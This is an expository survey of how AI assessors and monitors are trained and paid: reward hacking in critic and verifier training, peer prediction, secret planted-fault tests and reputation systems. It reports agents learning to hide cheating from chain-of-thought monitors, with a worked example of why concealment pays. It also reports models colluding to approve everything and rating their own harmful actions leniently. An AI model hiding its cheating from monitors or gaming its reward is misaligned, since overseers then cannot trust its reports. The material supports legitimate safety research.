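A critic trained only on whether its feedback improves a partner's answers may never learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. It could write "check your working" every time and still help a partner that makes careless mistakes. *Critique-RL* (2025) treats judging correctness and giving helpful feedback as separate abilities. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards both, so a critic receives less reward if it helps its partner but misjudges the answer.

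### Training solvers and assessors together

In the schemes above, something outside the two models still scores the answers. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this outside scorer in *CoMAS*. They trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems in maths, coding and science, without an answer key. The system picks a copy at random for each step. One writes a solution, another looks for flaws in it, and a third reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3.

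| Score | Meaning | Solver's reward | Evaluator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is correct and the criticism is wrong or unhelpful | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The solution is mostly correct, with minor flaws that the evaluator found | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The solution is wrong and the evaluator found a serious mistake | 0 | 1 |

The scorer receives a reward of 0 for a valid score and −1 for output in the wrong format, so its reward does not depend directly on which agent wins. The evaluator's reward does depend on this. Because the evaluator gets no reward for confirming that a correct solution is correct, it always does better by persuading the scorer that something is wrong.

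Training raised the average accuracy of a model working alone by about 1.5 points across seven standard tests. A comparison method that learned from known answers raised it by about 1 point, so the models' own assessments were at least as useful here as an answer key. The largest improvement came when the models worked together in a set-up called AutoGen, where training raised accuracy on school-level maths problems from 52.6% to 72.4%. This recovered only part of the accuracy lost by working together, since the same model, untrained and working alone, got 84% on these problems.

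The number and variety of assessors affected the results. When one agent filled all the roles, training slightly reduced accuracy in two of the four set-ups. A pair from different model families did better than a pair of identical models, perhaps because identical models share blind spots. Average rewards stayed close to 0.5 throughout training, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of stability. This is weak evidence, because the solver's and evaluator's rewards always add up to 1, whether or not the scores are right.

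*RL Tango* (2025) uses an answer key to train a verifier, which assesses another model's solutions. That model, the solver, writes a solution in steps, and the verifier marks each step correct or incorrect and then gives an overall verdict. The solver's reward combines the correctness of its final answer with the verifier's marks for the steps. The verifier's reward is 1 if its verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, plus a smaller reward for following the required format.

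The solver averaged 37.0% on five sets of competition maths problems when trained using GRPO with rewards for final answers alone, and 46.1% when training also used the verifier's marks. Both solvers trained for 200 steps, but the second also required computation to run and train a verifier. The verifier improved too. Although it had never received feedback on individual steps, it scored 43.9 on a test of finding the mistaken step in a solution, compared with 32.6 for a standard model of the same size.

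The verifier in *RL Tango* at first learned to reject every solution, because most early solutions were incorrect. If nine out of ten are incorrect, a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. The researchers corrected this by giving more weight to the rare correct solutions. In a smaller experiment, the solver had to join the last letters of several words. When the researchers froze the verifier while it was still inaccurate, the solver ended up less accurate than one trained with no verifier.

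*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains one model both to write solutions and to judge them. The model earns a reward when its judgement matches the known label. This avoids using a second model, but it relies even more heavily on the labels, since a model may overrate its own solutions.

### Learning to satisfy the assessor

All of these methods reward a model for what an assessor or an answer key accepts, which may differ from what the developer wants. A model can then earn a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which is called reward hacking. This is especially likely when the assessor is also a model in training, because the assessor may learn to cooperate with the cheating.

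When Xue and colleagues removed the scorer from CoMAS, the models learned to approve every solution. In this version, a solver received a higher reward when more evaluators supported its solution, and evaluators received higher rewards when they were consistent with one another. Rewards climbed from about 0.8 towards the maximum of 1, while accuracy on the standard tests fell below that of the untrained model. (Peer prediction, which rewards assessors for reports that help predict other assessors' reports, has to be designed to avoid this kind of blanket approval.) When Xue and colleagues instead removed the evaluators and let the models score solutions directly, the scores became harsher over time, and accuracy again fell below the untrained model's.

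An actor can also learn to fool an assessor that isn't cooperating with it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on agents trained against a monitor that read their chain of thought. The agents kept cheating, but their written reasoning stopped showing it.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for cheating and an average of 0.4 for working honestly, and loses 1 if the monitor sees it planning to cheat. Cheating openly then gets 0, which is worse than honest work, but cheating without writing about it still gets 1. If the agent sometimes cheats this way, training will make that behaviour more common.

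OpenAI's researchers suggested getting around this by training only against monitors that see the agent's output and not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports two ways in which this can also hide the cheating. A model that learns to make its output look safe may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. And because the output follows from the reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning tends to come before innocent-looking output, so training rewards both. The paper also tests two remedies, using separate models to write the reasoning and the output, and applying the output penalty only to the words of the output. Both helped keep the reasoning readable without an overall loss of performance.

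It isn't clear how far these results apply to large systems. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) gave an early account of the effect. Rohin Shah observed in a comment that this work involved a single task and a cheat that needed little or no reasoning. An agent that has to plan a complicated cheat in writing would find it harder to leave the plan out.

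A model's reasoning can become less informative to a monitor even when the monitor's verdicts don't affect the reward. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), models trained on two kinds of task, BigMath and Lean4, earned rewards only for the task, but a monitor reading their reasoning became much less accurate as training went on. When the monitor's verdicts also counted towards the reward, cheating spread more slowly, but the models still learned to cheat, and their reasoning hid it sooner and more thoroughly.

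OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, though OpenAI calls its measures imperfect. This is a concern because a model needs that control to hide something from a monitor deliberately, although having it doesn't mean the model is hiding anything.

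### Whether to train on a monitor's verdicts

A developer with a monitor that detects cheating can train the agent on its verdicts or use them only for detection. One reason to train on them is that many tasks have no tests or answer key, so an assessor's opinion may be the only reward available, as it was for most of the code repairs in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. A monitor used only for detection will also keep finding the same faults, because the agent never learns to avoid them. If the developer ignores the verdicts during training and cheating passes the tests, the ordinary reward trains the agent to cheat more.

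The main argument against training an agent on a monitor's verdicts is that a low flag rate is then weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a monitor flags 20% of an agent's work before training and 1% afterwards. The drop is fairly good evidence that the agent cheats less if the verdicts played no part in training. But an agent trained against the monitor may have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and the developer can't tell from the flag rate alone whether this has happened. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) regard readable reasoning as a useful but fragile source of evidence, and urge developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

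Developers can also act on a verdict without turning it into a reward. If a monitor finds an agent exploiting a faulty test, developers can fix the test, which removes the reward for every agent that exploits it, including those the monitor missed. Discarding the flagged runs and training on the rest is riskier, because the remaining runs include any cheating that escaped the monitor. Training therefore still favours agents that hide their cheating.

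Another option is to reward informative reasoning. The information-theory paper uses mutual information, which is higher when a reader can learn more about the output from the reasoning before it. This reward needs no monitor and no labelled examples of cheating, and in those experiments it kept the reasoning readable and prevented cheating. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a similar reward to repair models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Monitoring improved in all three models they tried, including one trained against a monitor. However, reasoning can predict an answer well, and so score highly, without revealing why the model chose it.

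The risk of training on a verdict depends largely on what the verdict is based on. If a verifier's accuracy is checked against an answer key, as in *RL Tango*, a solver that fools the verifier still loses reward for a wrong final answer. *RL Tango* also reduces the weight on the verifier's marks from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, so that the solver has less to gain from exploiting them later. The case against training on a monitor's verdicts is strongest when the monitor reads an agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent, because those verdicts are hard to check by other means and the agent can change what it writes without changing what it does.

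A developer who trains on an assessor's verdicts can keep a separate check that never affects the reward. In the version of CoMAS without a scorer, the models rated one another's work more and more highly, and only the standard tests showed that the work was getting worse. The check needs to use different evidence or a different kind of assessor, because a trick that fools the training assessor may otherwise work on the check too. Developers also have to use the check sparingly. If they run many versions of the training and keep the model that scores best on the check, they are selecting for models that satisfy it, even though it never affected the reward.

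## Getting careful and truthful reports from the assessors

An assessor with interests of its own may not check the work, or may check it and withhold what it finds. Checking takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to others. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) shows how to reward honest ratings when nobody can verify the truth. One of its examples of careless rating comes from Slashdot, a news site whose users earn points for rating comments. Staff there noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments.

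An assessor that has looked may still prefer to keep quiet, out of kindness or for fear of retaliation. Where two parties rate each other, as buyers and sellers do on eBay, a kind report may also bring a kind one in return. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a monitor who faces threats from the agent it reports on. If the principal intervenes whenever the monitor reports a problem, the agent can infer that the monitor spoke up and carry out the threat. (Language models can also be lenient without any incentive, particularly towards their own work.)

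### People who pay to punish

People will sometimes pay to hold others to account even when they gain nothing by it. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this on 112 students playing a social dilemma in groups of four. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each contributed token paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the other three gained 1.2 in total.

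In half of the rounds, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. If all players were purely selfish, they would never punish someone they were unlikely to meet again, so the option should have made no difference. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

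| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the rest, and they punished larger shortfalls more severely. In the fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to wipe out about two-thirds of the round's earnings. Players in these groups who were punished for giving less than the full 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89% of the time. Players also punished in extra sessions where nobody met the same person twice, even in the last round, so they were not punishing only to get better treatment later.

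With punishment, groups earned about 40% less in the first round than they did without it. By the last round they earned more with punishment, by about 20% in the fixed groups and 10% in the changing ones. A system that runs for only a few rounds might therefore lose more from punishment than it gains.

The experiment didn't test whether people will pay to look, because the computer showed them everyone's contribution for free. Their willingness to punish also may not carry over to language models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a similar game with six Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Adding punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens in earlier research, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

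Three of the models punished generous players more than selfish ones. Receiving punishment in one round had almost no connection with handing it out in the next, so they weren't taking revenge. The largest model punished low contributors more, as people do. Teo treats these patterns as tentative because they changed with the wording and because the software counted unreadable answers as no punishment. The models also date from 2024 and are small by current standards. More capable models would not necessarily cooperate more, however. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which Teo cites, found that reasoning models free-ride more in games like this. A designer will probably have to reward self-interested assessors for careful reports.

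### Paying for a report by what it predicts

If the truth becomes known later, a designer can reward assessors for how well their reports matched it. Otherwise, the designer can use peer prediction, which rewards each assessor for how well its report predicts another assessor's report.

Suppose two assessors separately inspect each of a coding agent's actions, 20% of which are faulty, and each assessor's impression is right 80% of the time. An assessor will see a fault in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of actions, and half of these actions will actually be faulty. So if one assessor sees a fault, the chance that the other does too is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. If the first assessor sees no fault, the chance that the action is faulty is only about 6%, and the chance that the other assessor sees a fault falls to 0.235.

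Paying the assessors for agreeing with each other wouldn't work. An assessor that saw a fault would match an honest colleague half the time whichever report it gave, so the payment would give it no reason to tell the truth. If only 10% of actions were faulty, reporting "no fault" would match 62% of the time, and the assessor would earn more by hiding the fault.

Miller and colleagues instead turn each report into a forecast of the other one. If I report a fault, the designer forecasts a 0.50 chance that my colleague will too, and if I report no fault, the forecast is 0.235. I then receive a logarithmic score:

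payment = ln (probability that the forecast gave to the other assessor's actual report)

| My report | Payment if the other reports a fault | Payment if the other reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| No fault | −1.45 | −0.27 |

Suppose I have seen a fault and my colleague is honest. Reporting the fault earns me −0.69. Falsely reporting "no fault" earns −1.45 half the time and −0.27 the other half, an average of −0.86, so the truthful report earns more. If I have seen no fault, saying so earns −0.55 on average, while a false alarm earns −0.69. I don't have to do these calculations myself if I trust the designer to do them correctly and my colleague to be honest. The payments are all negative, but adding 1.45 to each would fix that without changing which report earns the most.

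The designer can also increase the payments to make checking worthwhile. An assessor earns −0.59 on average if it checks and reports honestly, and −0.65 if it reports "no fault" without checking, so checking gains it only about 0.05. If a check costs the assessor 1, the designer has to multiply every payment by slightly more than 19. Reporting a fault then pays about 3 more than hiding it, so the actor could still get the assessor to hide a fault by offering a favour worth more than that.

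The method requires the designer to know how common faults are and how accurate the assessors are, and the assessors have to hold the same beliefs. Their mistakes also have to be independent. Two copies of one language model may overlook the same bug, and both will then earn the higher payment for agreeing that there is no fault.

If assessors report one after another, and the designer scores each report on how well it predicts the next, the last assessor has no later report to predict and so no reason to be honest. The one before it then has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by scoring the last few assessors against each other in a ring and keeping their reports secret until all of them have reported.

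### When every assessor reports that all is well

Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither assessor can gain by changing its behaviour if the other doesn't. But there are other equilibria, such as both assessors always reporting "no fault". Each then earns −0.27 on every action, compared with an average of −0.59 for honest reporting, and neither has to check anything. An assessor that reported a fault while the other didn't would earn −0.69.

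Assessors can all end up saying "no fault" automatically without agreeing to do so. An assessor that sees a fault does better by reporting it only if there is more than a 72% chance that its colleague is reporting honestly rather than saying "no fault" automatically. If assessors start out careless, learning from these payments could make them more careless. In the CoMAS experiments, the models similarly learned to approve every solution once the separate scorer was removed.

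One way to prevent this is to compare some reports with evidence the designer trusts. As Miller and colleagues point out, a designer who can verify the facts can simply pay for reports that predict them. Suppose the designer secretly scores 10% of reports against those of a trusted assessor with the same 80% accuracy. This isn't enough if every report is paid at the same rate, but it is enough if payments on that 10% are more than 23 times as large as payments on the rest. The designer needs a trusted source for those cases, and the assessors must not be able to tell which cases those are.

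Another remedy changes the payment so that honesty earns at least as much as any other equilibrium. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version that subtracts what a forecaster could have predicted without the report:

payment = ln P(other's report, given this report) − ln P(other's report)

Honest assessors in the example now earn 0.03 on average. If both assessors always report "no fault", a forecaster who has noticed this will predict "no fault" with certainty before reading anything, so the reports add no information and the assessors earn 0.

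This works only if the forecaster's predictions match how the assessors currently behave. If the predictions still assumed honest reports, an assessor would earn 0.12 for every "no fault", which is more than honesty earns. Qiu and colleagues include a reward for accurate forecasts, but they didn't use it in their experiments. The assessors' reward is also the same for an honest pair as for a pair that always swaps "fault" and "no fault", because the swapped reports carry the same information.

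The assessors may also disagree about how common faults are. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still very nearly the best choice if there are enough participants and forecasters, all drawn from the same varied population. A lie that exploits one forecaster's beliefs is less likely to work on a large group. The proof assumes a limit on how far beliefs can differ, and it covers only participants that lie on their own, not groups that collude.

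### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues applied this method to language models that answer questions. The reports are the actors' own answers, typically 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning. A separate model, the assessor, estimates how likely one actor's answer is before and after reading another actor's answer. An answer scores well if reading it makes the other answers easier to predict.

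They wanted to know whether a tiny assessor could make a much larger model truthful again after training had made it deceptive. The assessor had 135 million parameters, and the model had 8 billion. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy.
2. Four copies of the original model, one of them under instructions to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. The assessor scored the answers without an answer key.
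3. They trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

The last step restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on an assessor's direct ratings of answer quality, even when the assessor was a 7-billion-parameter model.

A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The actors in each test were copies of one model, instructed either to answer honestly or to deceive. When the actors were 5 to 20 times the size of the assessor, the assessor's direct ratings were worse than guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the actors were more than 100 times larger, and it generally became more reliable as the size gap grew.

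Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the assessor to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so a witness makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot, false testimony does a lot of damage, and the difference in scores is larger.

The advantage of a weak assessor isn't consistent, however. The next table shows how often the honest answer scored higher when the actors were copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

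| Assessor | Questions on which the honest answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion parameters | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 80.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 76.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 44.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 74.1% |

The 3-billion-parameter assessor did worse than a coin toss, while an assessor more than twice that size did almost as well as the smallest one, so size alone is a poor guide for choosing an assessor. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several on a small set of questions with known answers.

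Telling honest answers from deceptive ones is also different from telling right answers from wrong ones. In a test with actors of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter assessor had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness. The correlation was −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter assessor, so wrong answers tended to score higher, but that model's direct ratings had a correlation of 0.24. A developer with a capable, trusted assessor would do better to ask it for ratings directly. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

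Most of the deceivers in these experiments had been told to deceive, which may make them easier to catch than a model that has learned to mislead people. But small assessors also had the advantage against a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

Several deceivers are harder to deal with than one. In groups of four, a 7-billion-parameter assessor gave honest actors higher scores when there was one deceiver, but gave the deceivers higher scores when there were two or three. A 0.36-billion-parameter assessor still scored honest actors higher with two deceivers, and gave mixed results with three. Even so, each actor in this test could have raised its own score by switching to honesty. But the deceivers hadn't coordinated their lies, and a group that did might be harder to detect.

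### Who monitors the monitor

Peer prediction needs at least two reports to compare, so it can't help a principal who has only one monitor. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) begins with such a case, in which Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count the money. If she pays him a bonus whenever he reports a mismatch, he can report one without counting.

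Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage until he has counted.

The same contract works when a monitor watches another agent. The principal usually asks the actor for sound work but occasionally, in secret, asks it to commit a fault. If the principal asks for sound work with probability μ, the monitor's payments are:

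- 1/μ for reporting sound work when the principal asked for sound work
- 1/(1 − μ) for reporting a fault when the principal asked for one
- nothing for any other report

Suppose the principal asks for a fault 10% of the time, and pays 1.11 for a correct report of "sound" and 10 for a correct report of "fault". A monitor that always reports "sound" earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 on average, and one that always reports "fault" earns 0.1 × 10 = 1. A monitor that checks is right in both cases and earns 2 on average. If a check costs 1, the monitor nets the same whether or not it checks, and slightly larger payments make checking the better choice.

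In this example the actor always does what the principal asks, but a real coding agent also introduces faults by accident. A monitor that reports an accidental fault earns nothing, because the principal had asked for sound work. If the monitor can't tell accidental faults from requested ones, it should still report them, because catching a requested fault pays much more. If 20% of the agent's ordinary work contains accidental faults, a check is worth 0.8 instead of 1, so the principal has to raise the payments by a quarter.

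But if the monitor can tell requested faults from accidental ones, it earns the most by reporting the requested faults and passing the accidental ones as sound. The requested faults therefore have to look like the agent's natural mistakes, which may be difficult when the monitor is a capable language model that has learned to recognise tests.

The contract also asks a lot of the principal:

- It has to keep each request secret from the monitor, with a record that proves afterwards what it asked for.
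- It has to commit to the payments in advance. Rahman notes that the actor couldn't serve as the principal, because it would ignore its own requests to avoid paying the monitor.
- It needs a large budget. The rarer the requests, the larger the reward for catching one, so a principal that asks for a fault once in every hundred actions has to pay 100 each time the monitor catches it. In practice, there may be a limit on what it can pay.
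- It has to bear the cost of the faults, and make sure that any the monitor misses do no harm.

To avoid the damage the faults cause, Rahman suggests asking the actor to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of its socks. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be adding an unusual comment to the code. Finding the comment would prove that the monitor had opened the file, but not that it had looked for bugs.

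The actor could also defeat the contract by telling the monitor what the principal asked for, since neither would then have to make any effort. Rahman replies that the two can still settle on keeping the request secret, but the contract doesn't force them to. Agents that share a memory or a message channel would need to be kept apart.

Similar tests are already common. Airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images of known quality. Developers can also plant faults just to measure how many a deployed monitor misses, which doesn't require rewarding the monitor.

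Adding a second monitor to watch the first doesn't necessarily help. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of monitors who have no ethical motives and can bargain with their neighbours to avoid punishment. In this model, no monitoring is possible if rewards and punishments are limited. Secret tests avoid the need for a long chain because the principal already knows the right answer, but they don't prevent side deals.

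### How much supervision to buy

Once the principal has to pay for monitoring, it also has to decide how large a team to monitor and how good a supervisor to hire. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models this decision. The principal can't see each worker agent's effort. An effort of *e* costs a worker ½*ce*², so doubling the effort quadruples the cost, and *c* is lower for more efficient workers. In the basic version, an automatic system measures performance. Ray then replaces that system with a supervisor agent that has its own interests. The supervisor measures performance more accurately when it works harder, but the principal has to give it a reason to do so.

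Ray proves that, with either kind of monitoring, the principal should respond to changed conditions, such as more uncertain work, by changing the size of the team and leaving the workers' incentives as they are. If agents differ in ability, the efficient arrangement matches the best supervisors with the best workers.

That is consistent with the success of tiny assessors in peer prediction, because the two kinds of assessor do different jobs. Ray's supervisor has to measure how well a worker performed, and a better supervisor gets a clearer measurement. The assessor in peer prediction only has to estimate whether one answer makes another more likely.

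The model is theoretical, and most of the analysis assumes that the workers are identical and respond to economic incentives. Language models fit it loosely. A developer can often set how much text a monitor reads or how long it reasons, without rewarding it for the effort. But the developer can't directly control whether the monitor uses that time well, so rewards still matter when training it.

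### Pooling reports over time

Some systems have no principal to pay for reports, but their agents can remember how earlier dealings turned out. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents a reputation system for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were offering fake or damaged files. The system combines everyone's ratings and gives more weight to ratings from agents that others trust.

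Each agent i subtracts the number of bad files it has received from agent j from the number of good ones. It replaces any negative result with zero, then divides by its total for all agents. The result, c_ij, is the share of its trust that i gives to j. Because the shares always add up to 1, an agent can't boost a friend by submitting enormous ratings. The trust that the whole network places in agent i is then

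trust in i = sum over all agents j of (c_ji × trust in j)

Each agent's trust depends on the others', so the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose there are three agents. A gives 75% of its trust to B and 25% to C. B gives all of its trust to A, and C divides its trust equally between A and B. If each agent starts with a trust value of 1/3, the first round gives A 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.50, B 0.42 and C 0.08. After more rounds, the values settle at 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12. C ends up with little trust because only A trusts it, and A gives it only a quarter of its trust. This doesn't necessarily mean C's files are bad, since an agent's share of trust is zero whether it has provided mostly bad files or no files at all.

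Now add D and E, which give all their trust to each other. If all five agents start with 0.2, this pair keeps its combined 0.4 forever, even if nobody else trusts either of them. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues choose a few agents to trust from the start, such as the network's designers, and send them a fixed fraction *a* of all trust in every round:

trust in i = (1 − *a*) × sum over all agents j of (c_ji × trust in j) + *a* × p_i

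Here p_i is agent i's share of this starting trust, which is zero for ordinary agents. D and E now lose a fraction *a* of their combined trust each round, so it shrinks towards zero if no outsider trusts them.

Colluders can still gain if they earn some outside trust, for instance by providing a few good files. The formula implies that the pair's combined trust settles at (1 − *a*)/*a* times the trust outsiders send it. With *a* at 0.1, that is nine times, so outside trust of 0.02 becomes 0.18. Raising *a* to 0.5 removes the multiplication, but it gives the starting agents much more influence than everyone else's experience. The starting agents must also all be outside the colluding group.

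An agent could also lie about its own trust value, so several other agents calculate the value and settle any disagreement by majority vote. In simulations, the system substantially reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of the agents were colluding against it.

EigenTrust has an easier task than most monitoring systems, because the person who downloads a file usually finds out whether it works. A subtle bug in a patch may stay hidden for months, and until then a good rating of the patch is unverified. The method also assumes that agents which provide good files will give honest ratings. This is less plausible for coding agents, since an agent that writes excellent patches may still approve another agent's bad ones. A designer who adapts the method for code review should keep separate records of how well each agent writes code and how accurate its reviews turn out to be.

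## Bias when AI models judge themselves and each other

A language model can judge work too leniently even when nobody rewards it for leniency. Researchers have measured three biases of this kind, which are easy to confuse:

- Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. For example, a coding agent might give its patch 8 out of 10 just after writing it, but give the same patch 4 if a user pasted it into a new conversation.
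- Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own answer over a better one when it compares the two.
- Peer-preservation is a model's tendency to act against instructions to protect another agent from shutdown, for instance by passing work that should fail.

These biases differ, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Payments for truthful reports may not help much, since these models had no incentive to mislead. The problem is not rare in code review, where Copilot often reviews its own pull requests.

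### Rating an action just after taking it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears in the conversation. They had models write patches for real software bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then ran the project's own tests to see which patches worked. The model saw the patch in one of three ways:

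- In the neutral version, the patch appears in a new conversation, as something the user has supplied for review.
- In the previous-turn version, the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn version, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

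The AUROC was 0.99 in the neutral version, so in about one of every hundred pairs of a working and a faulty patch, the model rated them in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version, which means about 8 and 11 wrong pairs in a hundred. Rating every patch a point higher wouldn't have changed the AUROC, because the order would have stayed the same. It fell because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones.

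The bias also affected judgements about safety. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In another test, models handled a company's email and sometimes leaked confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked the document. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

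Simply telling a model that it wrote something has much less effect. When Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new conversation, the average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. In a similar test described in *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents reviewed Python snippets with randomly assigned author labels and didn't favour code labelled as their own company's.

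Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a tiny bias from labels. The model graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when the prompt attributed them to another instance of Claude. So the strong effect seems to come from the model having just acted in the conversation, not from knowing the author's name. Khullar and colleagues compare it to the way people defend decisions they have already made, though they don't know what causes it in models. Letting the model reason for longer made no consistent difference.

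### Why tests on fixed examples miss it

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. Khullar and colleagues found that such tests can hide the bias almost completely. When a model rated patches it hadn't written, both biased formats scored 0.99, as good as the neutral version.

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 faulty patches from other models. The monitor rates 95 of them below 5, so the developer lets any patch rated 5 or higher skip human review. The same model then starts reviewing its own patches, in the conversation where it wrote them, and rates the faulty ones two points higher than it would have in the test. Faulty patches that would have scored 3 or 4 now skip human review, and the developer could not have seen this in the test results, which covered only other models' patches.

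Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias, but developers can't rely on them to do so. In a set of scenarios with scam emails and malware pop-ups, ratings shifted noticeably even though the model doing the rating hadn't generated the actions.

The remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation, along with the context the reviewer needs to understand it, and present it as material for review. The same model can still review it. A new conversation uses more computation than a follow-up question because the model has to read everything again. A developer who wants to keep using follow-up questions should at least test them on actions the model has just taken.

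Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier in short, simple conversations, so it isn't clear how large the bias would be in newer models or in an agent that has been working for hours. The models showed this bias even though they were very unlikely to be scheming, so a model's leniency toward its own harmful actions is weak evidence that it is deliberately colluding with itself. Ruling out collusion also doesn't show that a model can be trusted to check itself.

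### Choosing one's own answer over a better one

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them. But a model that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since its answers may be better. Later researchers therefore counted only cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative.

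Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this still isn't enough. If a judge got a question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, so it may not be able to tell which of two answers is right. A judge that guesses will pick its own wrong answer half the time, and this looks like strong self-preference. To correct for this, they repeated each comparison with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's:

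self-preference = chance of picking its own worse answer − chance of picking another model's worse answer

A judge compares the same better answer with its own wrong answer and with another model's wrong answer. If it picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the other model's 45% of the time, only 5 percentage points come from self-preference, and the other 45 come from poor judgement.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the experiments of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. Some of the individual results are striking:

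| Judge and task | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, competition maths | 48.1% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The last row uses the same kind of task as the 2024 study. GPT-4 picked its own worse summaries almost half the time, but it picked other models' worse summaries even more often, so there was no sign of self-preference. (Another model decided which summary was worse, and that is harder to settle than whether a maths answer is right.)

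Some self-preference remained after the control, particularly in larger models. The control also changed which models looked most biased. On coding problems, Qwen 2.5 72B went from the third-lowest measured bias to the highest, so a developer who chose it for its low uncorrected figure would have made a poor choice. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

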